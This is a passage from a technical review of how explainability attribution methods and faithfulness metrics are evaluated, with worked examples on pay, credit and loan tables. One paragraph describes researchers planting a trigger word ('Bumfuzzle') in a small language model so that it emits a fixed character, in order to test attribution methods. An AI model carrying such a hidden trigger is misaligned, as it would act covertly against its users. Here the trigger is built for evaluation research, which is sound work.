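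Completeness sounds demanding, but it constrains only the total. Suppose a model calculates weekly pay by multiplying hours ($x_1$) by the hourly rate ($x_2$). For this model, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same scores:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 + b_2) \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 - b_2)(x_1 + b_1)$$

They add up to $x_1x_2 - b_1b_2$ for every possible baseline. For someone who works 40 hours at €20, this gives:

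| Baseline | Baseline's pay | Score for hours | Score for rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours at €0 | €0 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 30 hours at €20 | €600 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 50 hours at €10 | €500 | −150 | 450 | 300 |

In the first row, hours matter as much as the rate. In the second, only hours matter, and in the third, they count against the worker. All three attributions are complete, and we can judge which comparison is sensible only by knowing about pay.

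Even with a fixed baseline, the attributions depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients takes a straight line. A path that started from zero and changed the hours first and then the rate would give hours 0 and the rate 800, which is also complete. Some variants designed for photographs follow a path through blurred copies of the picture, and a table has no such path.

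A method could also give the centre pixel the whole difference $f(x) - f(b)$. It would be complete and implementation-invariant, but almost always wrong. The sensitivity and dummy axioms would rule it out, but what they require depends on the baseline and on $v$. For example, the earlier model approves anyone who earns over €2,000 a month. For an applicant who earns €5,000 and a baseline of €1,000, sensitivity requires a nonzero score for income, and the plain gradient violates it by giving zero. If the baseline is €3,000 instead, the output doesn't change, so sensitivity no longer requires a nonzero score.

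The credit example with the home and tax columns shows the same for the Shapley axioms. Marginal substitution gave the columns 0.5 and 0, and conditional substitution gave them 0.25 each. Both results satisfy all four axioms. The tax column is a dummy under one definition of $v$ but not under the other, so the axioms can be applied only after someone decides what it means for a column to be missing. Implementation invariance has a similar gap. The model that reads the home column and the one that reads the tax column agree on every real applicant but not on every conceivable one, so whether they must get the same attributions depends on which inputs the comparison includes.

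Axioms are still useful for identifying which assumptions separate two methods. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and want researchers to report the baseline, the path and the definition of absence along with the scores.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests based on the principle that an attribution can't be explaining the model if it stays the same when the model changes completely. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting with the last layer and adding one layer at a time until the whole network was random, and compared the attribution at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels, then compared its attributions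 with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as suitable for any explanation method, but they ran them only on images.

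Deciding whether two attributions differ is harder than it sounds. When the top layers were random, Integrated Gradients maps of a bird still showed the bird, and a rank correlation based on the size of the scores reflected this. A rank correlation that took account of signs dropped to zero almost at once. Another measure they used, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch. It multiplies one factor for how close the average scores are by another for how far the scores rise and fall together. The second factor is

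$$\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(A, B) + c}{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) + c},$$

where Cov is the covariance between the two maps' scores in the patch, Var is the variance of each map's scores there, and $c$ is a constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise does extremely well on this test. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the second factor is small and the maps count as very different. The test therefore favours methods with noisy maps, and plain gradients are notoriously noisy.

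A faithful attribution should often stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are scrambled. Write the network as $g(h(x))$, where $h$ stands for the lower layers and $g$ for the scrambled upper ones. If $h$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so the pixel should score zero before and after scrambling. Some architectures also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has such connections, the class scores before and after scrambling a layer were clearly correlated. How much an attribution should change therefore depends on the architecture, and nobody has a formula for the right amount.

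Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar maps could both be correct. They built tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, each picture contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the check, as did plain gradients.

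Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, applied the weight test to text. On photographs, Integrated Gradients maps kept much of their structure as the weights were randomized, mainly because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so parts of the image show up in the map. On film-review sentences, randomizing the weights made a BERT model's attributions unrelated to the originals. BERT represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the researchers suggest that positive and negative scores cancel out when summed over the list.

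One paper concludes that results for images don't transfer directly to text, but it used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Rank correlation for the images also fell to about zero after the last layer was scrambled, so at least part of the difference between the domains comes from the measure. SSIM treats neighbouring features as related, so reordering a table's columns would change the result.

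Guided backpropagation has done well in other tests. Binder and colleagues found that it clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they blurred parts of photographs, and it was among the three best methods in the Connect Four tournament. But a method can also do well in the tournament by picking out helpful pieces, even if it doesn't explain the agent's decisions. Repeating the tournament with attributions from an agent with scrambled weights would help show whether this is happening. If guided backpropagation still chose equally helpful pieces, it would not be explaining the agent.

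The weight test is best at rejecting methods that ignore the model. It is of little use for judging which of two methods that pass is more faithful.

### One formula for ten metrics

Guo and colleagues' DeepFaith attempts to find what faithfulness metrics for different domains have in common. Four of its ten metrics, including Faithfulness Correlation and infidelity, take this form:

$$\tau\left[\left(\sum_{j \in I_i} s_j\right)_{i=1}^{N},\; \left(\Delta\left[f(x),\, f(x \setminus I_i)\right]\right)_{i=1}^{N}\right]$$

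The evaluator picks $N$ sets of features, $I_1$ to $I_N$, and records each set's total attribution score and the effect $\Delta$ of removing the set from the input. The metric is the correlation $\tau$ between these scores and effects across the $N$ sets. The other six metrics, including deletion and insertion, use only the order of the features and average the output as features are removed or restored.

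DeepFaith unifies the metrics partly by changing them. Infidelity was originally a squared error, so doubling every score would change it. DeepFaith redefines it as a correlation, which doubling the scores doesn't affect.

The main theorem concerns an attribution that achieves the highest possible correlation for every input and every choice of sets. If a set with a higher total score had a smaller effect than another set, changing the scores could improve the correlation, so the ideal scores must rank all sets by their effects. For example, the three top features have the highest total score of any three, so removing them must have the largest effect of any three. The same holds at each step of a deletion test, so the attribution is optimal there too.

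The proof assumes that such an attribution exists, but often none can. In the earlier example "This film is not good", deleting "not" lowered the output by 0.92, deleting "good" lowered it by 0.35, and deleting both lowered it by 0.45. Because deleting "good" alone lowers the output, "good" needs a positive score. But deleting both words lowers the output less than deleting "not" alone, so "good" also needs a negative score. A score can't be both positive and negative, so one negation is enough to make the condition impossible to meet.

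The formula also leaves the evaluator to choose the sets, and Guo and colleagues chose differently for each kind of data:

| Setting | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features removed at a time | 3,136 pixels | 10 tokens | 1 column |
| Approximate share of the input | 6% | 2–8% | 13–14% |
| Random sets for Faithfulness Correlation | 50 or 100 | 100 | 30 |

These choices are reasonable, since an evaluator can't remove 3,136 columns from a table that has eight. But they depend on domain knowledge, and earlier comparisons suggest that Faithfulness Correlation can change from useless to informative when the evaluator removes more of the input at a time. The replacement values often differ too. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) ran the same deletion test on a table of wines and on images of handwritten digits. They filled gaps in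 the table with values drawn to match the remaining columns, and gaps in the images with blur.

Guo and colleagues trained a network to approximate the ideal attribution, and it had the best or joint-best average rank on all 12 of their tasks. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because they used the same ten metrics to select its training examples and then trained it to maximise the correlation above. The detailed scores for one photograph task are also identical to those for an eye-scan task and don't match the summary, so at least that result is unreliable.

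### Does the explanation help?

Another approach is to measure whether an attribution helps someone with a task, such as predicting how the model will respond to a changed input. Schiller and colleagues describe a standard division of evaluations into tests that need only the model, studies in which people do simplified tasks, and studies in which real users do real work.

Counting participants' correct answers with and without an explanation gives evaluators a common unit, whether the participants are chess players or loan officers. A long explanation scores lower only if its length reduces the number of correct answers. Random attributions provide a control in any domain.

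However, studies with people are slow and expensive, and the results depend on who takes part. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. The chess maps, for example, may have worked mainly as hints. A better task would be to predict the program's move, including its mistakes, instead of finding the best move, because a map that simply marks the key pieces would then help less.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) used a program instead of a person to perform two tasks. The first was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the model's output, which a rejected loan applicant might want to know. The second was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The program saw only the feature's attribution score, which it compared with a threshold. The researchers determined the correct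 answer by running the model on 20 copies of the input, with the feature changed by up to 10% of its range. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The researchers suggest that the models for tables were simpler, so the slope at one point better predicted how the model behaved nearby.

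The choice of question may matter too. The experiments treated each pixel as a feature, but few people need to know what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter. They also left out categorical columns, where "10% of the range" has no meaning. Deciding which changes are worth asking about also takes knowledge of the domain.

Once the task is this precise, an attribution may be unnecessary, because one can run the model instead. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features and a model whose output never changes faster than its input. If a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this over 90% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing a whole photograph would first require deciding which pixels to group.

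### Why no method can answer every question

A theorem proved by Bilodeau and colleagues explains the poor results for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with freely chosen bends elsewhere, as neural networks can.

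Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours, A or B, a model shows near the input, and decides on the basis of the attribution alone. Let $c_A$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with behaviour A, and $c_B$ the lowest among those with behaviour B. Then

$$c_A + c_B \le 1.$$

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than a coin.

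Credit models with income as their only input show why. An applicant earns €3,000 a month, and the baseline income is €1,000. Two models give the applicant a 0.6 probability of approval and the baseline 0.2, so completeness fixes the score for income at 0.4 in both. But as income increases just past €3,000, one model's output rises and the other's falls, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether earning slightly more would help. The general proof does the same with larger inputs, leaving the model unchanged near the input and altering it far away so that the feature gets any chosen score.

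The scores correctly describe how the output differs from the baseline's, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions about small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and plain gradients do predict the effect of small enough changes. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so the scores could predict better on trained networks, though the experiments suggest that they often don't. Even in a very simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with random $a$, the researchers found conditions under which the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

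Gradients need their own assumptions when the input changes are larger. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers what a gradient at one point reveals about a model elsewhere. If the model could be any polynomial, the gradient reveals nothing, because for any labels at a finite number of other points, some polynomial fits them and has that gradient. The gradient is informative if the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly.

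Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reached a related limit from another direction. They showed that eight methods, including LIME, occlusion, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple model $g$ to the real model $f$. The methods differ in the neighbourhood of inputs on which they fit it and in how they measure the error $\ell$. Let $G$ be the set of simple models allowed, usually linear ones, and define

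$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\, \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x).$$

Under the "no free lunch" theorem, however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its error reaches at least $d$, the largest error of the best simple model. This is because every simple model has an error of at least $d$ at some input, and one can draw a neighbourhood around that input. For example, if $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, every straight line misses it by at least 0.5 somewhere. The tangent at zero is off by only 0.01 at $x = 0.1$ but by 1 at $x = 1$.

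If $f$ is itself one of the simple models, $d$ is zero and the theorem imposes no limit. The theorem also doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood contains any realistic inputs, so a method may still be good enough on all the inputs that occur in practice. It does rule out a single explanation that is best for all purposes. In a test on life-expectancy data, LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did better when features were set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did better when noise was added.

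Han and colleagues propose choosing a method whose explanation recovers the real model exactly when that model is simple enough. For continuous data, this criterion favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which return a linear model's coefficients, over methods that return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. As with OpenXAI, this builds in the assumption that users want to know slopes rather than contributions. For yes-or-no features, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion. For features with several distinct values, they find none of the eight methods suitable and recommend designing new ones.

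A third limit concerns rankings that people expect to survive retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no overall importance ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and order all the features without ties. In the credit example, one training run may produce a model that uses the home column and the next a model that uses the tax column, so a ranking that stays the same has to be wrong about one of them. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

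The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and report correlated features as tied. The average is stable, but it describes the group of models, so the reported tie is wrong for an applicant whose loan depends on the one model that uses only the home column.

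## How can a metric be tested before it is used on new data?

No general criterion can show in advance whether a metric will work on a new kind of data, so evaluators have to test the metric itself. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call this meta-evaluation. In their opening example, plain gradients ranked first of three attribution methods on one faithfulness metric and last on another. Without knowing the correct attributions, nobody can say which metric was right, but their software library, MetaQuantus, checks whether each metric behaves consistently by disturbing the input or the model.

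### Small and large disturbances

A small disturbance leaves the predicted class unchanged, while a large one changes it. For images, a small disturbance might add random values between −0.001 and 0.001 to the pixels, and a large one might add values between 0 and 1. MetaQuantus can instead disturb the model by multiplying every weight by a random number, which is very close to 1 for a small disturbance and spread widely around 1 for a large one. It then computes new attributions and scores them with the metric being tested. The scores should stay about the same after a small disturbance and get worse after a large one.

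The overall result is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{MC} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\bar{p}_{\text{small}} + (1 - \bar{p}_{\text{large}}) + R_{\text{small}} + W_{\text{large}}\right)$$

The two $\bar{p}$ terms are average p-values from a test that compares the scores before and after the disturbance. They are low when the scores have clearly shifted. $R_{\text{small}}$ is how often an attribution method keeps its rank after a small disturbance, and $W_{\text{large}}$ is how often a score gets worse after a large one.

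Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet photographs and three collections of smaller images. These are some of the ImageNet results, averaged over the input and model tests:

| Metric | Overall result | Ranks kept after small disturbances | Scores worse after large disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.698 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.697 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
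| Maximum sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Mass inside the region | 0.580 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Pointing game | 0.537 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.480 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The pointing game rarely reacted to large disturbances. The researchers suspect this is because even a scattered attribution often peaks inside the marked object when that object is big. Localisation metrics did react more on a dataset with smaller objects.

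Faithfulness Correlation has the opposite problem, because disturbances too small to change the prediction made its ranking of attribution methods essentially random. The ImageNet test ranked only three methods, and its value of 0.34 is close to chance, since random shuffling leaves each of three methods in its old place a third of the time. The metric's random sampling may be the cause.

No metric reached 1, but even an excellent metric would get only about 0.875 overall. This is because, if a small disturbance only adds random noise to the scores, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. A useless metric that gave every attribution the same score would be perfectly stable and never react, so it would get 0.5 overall, which is more than Faithfulness Correlation got.

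Requiring a metric to react is also questionable when the disturbance changes the model. Scrambling the weights creates a different model, which a good attribution method should explain equally well. For example, occlusion gives the exact contributions for any model that adds up its features. Faithfulness Correlation would correctly give occlusion a perfect score before and after the scrambling, and MetaQuantus would count the unchanged score against the metric.

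Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric can still be invalid if it consistently measures the wrong thing. They tested only image classification, and the disturbances used in a test have to suit the domain. Adding 0.001 to a pixel is harmless, but a yes-or-no value in a table can't be changed by a small amount.

Later work has examined whether the metrics themselves are valid. Chanin's tests of autoencoder metrics, for example, compared the scores with directions known in advance. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that whether an explanation counts as faithful depends on what it is taken to claim about the model. It identifies the choices within each metric and what they require of an explanation, rather than looking for one correct metric. An evaluator would therefore have to decide what an explanation is meant to claim before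 testing whether a metric checks that claim.

### Networks built by hand

*XAI-Units* provides test cases with a built-in ground truth. It sets the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour, much as a software unit test checks one function. It pairs each network with synthetic data and trains ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

In one case, a yes-or-no feature changes how much another feature counts. Suppose a client's credit score depends on salary $x$ and on age group $c$, which is 0 for younger clients and 1 for older ones. The network computes

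$$M(x, c) = \begin{cases} 0.2x & \text{if } c = 0 \\ 0.5x & \text{if } c = 1. \end{cases}$$

The weights here are only an illustration. For an older client with a salary of 4 (in whatever units the table uses), the output is 2.0. The benchmark defines the correct attribution by setting the salary to zero first and the age group second:

$$\phi_x = M(4, 1) - M(0, 1) = 2.0 \qquad \phi_c = M(0, 1) - M(0, 0) = 0$$

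Age gets no credit, although changing the age group alone would lower the output from 2.0 to 0.8. Setting age to zero first would give age a credit of 1.2 and leave 0.8 for salary. Shapley values average the two orders, which gives salary 1.4 and age 0.6. The "correct" attribution therefore holds only if salary is removed first.

Another case has features that cancel each other. A normal temperature normally lowers a patient's predicted risk, for instance, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Here the benchmark removes the cancelling feature first, the opposite order from the salary case. The table shows the average squared error of the attributions, where 0 is perfect:

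| Method | Weighted sum, hand-built | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Cancelling, hand-built | Cancelling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
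| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Every method in the table solves the weighted sum. On the interaction, even perfectly calculated Shapley values would show an error, because the benchmark uses a different order of removal. Kernel SHAP did much worse than Shapley sampling even though both estimate the same values, so the gap between them probably comes from poor estimation rather than the order of removal.

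The benchmark also exposed a fault in a popular software library's implementation of DeepLIFT, which had an average error of 62.9 on a case in which some features have no effect on the predicted class. The library applied a normalisation step to the wrong output, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. On real data, such a fault could easily be mistaken for a weakness of the method.

For text, the researchers trained a small language model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". The model always did so, yet occlusion scored only 0.078 for attributing the answer to that word. On a second version, trained more aggressively, occlusion scored 1.000 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. That version also became much worse at other tasks, and its accuracy on maths problems fell from about 50% to 8%. Planting a feature strongly enough to get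 a clear result can therefore change the model a great deal.

The main objection is that methods may behave differently on real models than on built ones. The researchers agree, but reply that only a built network is certain to work as intended, and that interactions and cancelling features also occur in real problems. They offer the trained networks as a partial check.

Results on those networks partly support the objection. In the cancelling case, the gradient methods did worse on the hand-built network than on the trained ones. The hand-built network cancels the two features inside a single unit, which makes the gradient zero. The researchers suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units. Hand-built networks are therefore more useful for showing that a method can fail than for predicting how often it will.

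An evaluator can use the same cases to test a metric by scoring attributions of known quality. For the older client, a deletion test that sets features to zero gives an average drop of 1.33 if salary is removed first and 1.07 if age is, so the correct order scores higher. But the test can't distinguish the benchmark's attribution from the Shapley values, because both rank salary first.

In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) notes a shortage of test datasets with precisely annotated explanations. He also describes experiments by Guidotti in which explanation methods missed relevant features and high fidelity scores could be misleading.

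### What should come with a metric?

Dembinsky and colleagues review 41 groups of metrics, which could be a starting point for anyone looking for a metric that suits tables. They classify each group by the quality it measures, the type of explanation it suits and how far it interferes with the input or model. They don't classify the groups by data format, so a reader can't use the scheme to find out which metrics have worked on tables. They did not test the metrics, but they found that few come with a threshold for a good score, and they recommend comparison with random or naive explanations.

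Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, looked for the gaps that surveys keep reporting. They identified five recurring problems in 11 surveys from 2021 to 2025:

1. Papers introduce metrics without stating which property they measure.
2. They report results without the conditions under which those results are valid.
3. Few original proposals test how sensitive or stable the metric is.
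4. Researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
5. Many metrics have no available code.

One proposed remedy is a card to accompany every paper that introduces a metric. The card records what the metric measures, whether the evaluation involves people, the models and data used, and every assumption. It also covers the code, the evidence that the metric works, known failures, and how the metric relates to others. One field is for describing how a method could score well without giving better explanations.

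According to the example card for the deletion test, a method could score well by choosing features whose removal creates strange inputs, and the test can mislead when features are correlated. The card lists images and text as uses, so a lender would at least learn that tables are not included.

But the card treats a high deletion score as good, while in the original definition by Petsiuk and colleagues a lower score is better. A card should prevent this kind of mistake, yet the template has no field for the formula or for which direction is better. A card also can't show whether a metric works in a domain where nobody has tried it.

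### Moving the deletion test to a loan table

There is no established procedure for moving a metric to a new domain. The following sequence is a synthesis of checks from several sources, not a standard, and it is untested as a whole:

| Check | Failure it would catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the unit of removal | Half-removed categories, such as an applicant with no employment status | Impossible combinations of valid values |
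| Test the blank record for each class | Low scores for one class because the blank record already favours it | Strange outputs for half-blank records |
| Compare with random orders | A test that gives every attribution about the same score | An attribution that beats chance by creating strange records |
| Adjust for the number of features | Differences that come only from the size of the table or the way the model combines columns | A poor replacement value, which affects the best and worst orders too |
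| Plant a known feature | A test that prefers wrong attributions | Failures on evidence unlike the planted kind |
| Report the settings | Comparisons between tests that differ in their settings | A poor choice that everyone reports and repeats |

Suppose a lender records eight facts about each applicant. Six are numbers, and the other two, employment and housing, are categories with three options each, so the model receives 12 columns. With a photograph, the evaluator would remove square patches, but columns have no natural neighbours, as the shuffle argument showed. Here it makes sense to remove whole facts, so all three employment columns are removed together. If the attribution method scored those columns separately, the evaluator can add up the scores provided they are contributions. Adding up slopes would mean little because the three options are mutually exclusive.

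Pereira and colleagues also gave each category option its own column before removing features one by one. If they treated each of those columns as a feature, some removals would have left applicants without a valid category.

The evaluator might replace removed facts with those of randomly drawn applicants and average the model's outputs. Replacing all eight facts gives the average prediction for all applicants, say 0.80 for "approve" and 0.20 for "reject". An applicant with a 0.95 probability of approval can then lose only 0.15 when all eight are replaced, while one with a 0.90 probability of rejection can lose 0.70. Equally good attributions could therefore get very different scores depending on the class, as in time series. Reporting results separately for each class would reveal this effect, and drawing replacements from the opposite class might reduce it. But combining facts from different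 applicants could still produce impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job.

Random orders show what score an attribution with no information would get on the test. For a small table of eight facts, the evaluator can work out the score of every possible order. There are 40,320 orders but only 256 combinations of facts to remove, so it is enough to run the model once on each combination. A photograph has too many pixels for the evaluator to run every combination.

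The same 256 combinations also give the best and worst possible scores, so the evaluator can use the normalisation that Edin and colleagues proposed for text. Suppose the average drop is 0.50 for the attribution, 0.55 for the best order and 0.25 for the worst. The normalised score is (0.50 − 0.25)/(0.55 − 0.25), or 0.83. Normalising makes scores easier to compare across tables with different numbers of facts. But if all eight facts contribute equally, the best and worst scores are the same and the formula divides by zero.

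The ordinary deletion test removes one fact per step for every method, so it doesn't need Huang and Chan's correction for how much of the input each method keeps.

The evaluator could plant a known feature by following a protocol that Sarpong and Commey describe for text: add a shortcut to the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether attributions rank it near the top. For the loan table, the evaluator could add a random yes-or-no code and change the training label to "reject" whenever the code is "yes". If changing the code to "yes" for new applicants makes the model reject them, the model uses the code. The deletion test should then give a better score to an attribution that ranks the code first than to one that ranks it last.

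One decisive column is an easy case, so it helps to plant a second pair of codes, either of which is enough for rejection, to see how the test handles redundant evidence, one of the failures on the deletion card. But both planted cases require training a new model, so they can't show which columns the lender's own model uses.

Finally, the evaluator reports the choices made at each step. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for attribution studies covers many of them, including how columns are grouped, what replaces a removed fact, the number of samples and the random seeds. It also includes which output the attribution explains, a choice that can change the result. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 is a tenth the size of a fall from 0.60 to 0.20, but in log-odds the two are nearly the same size (1.65 and 1.79).
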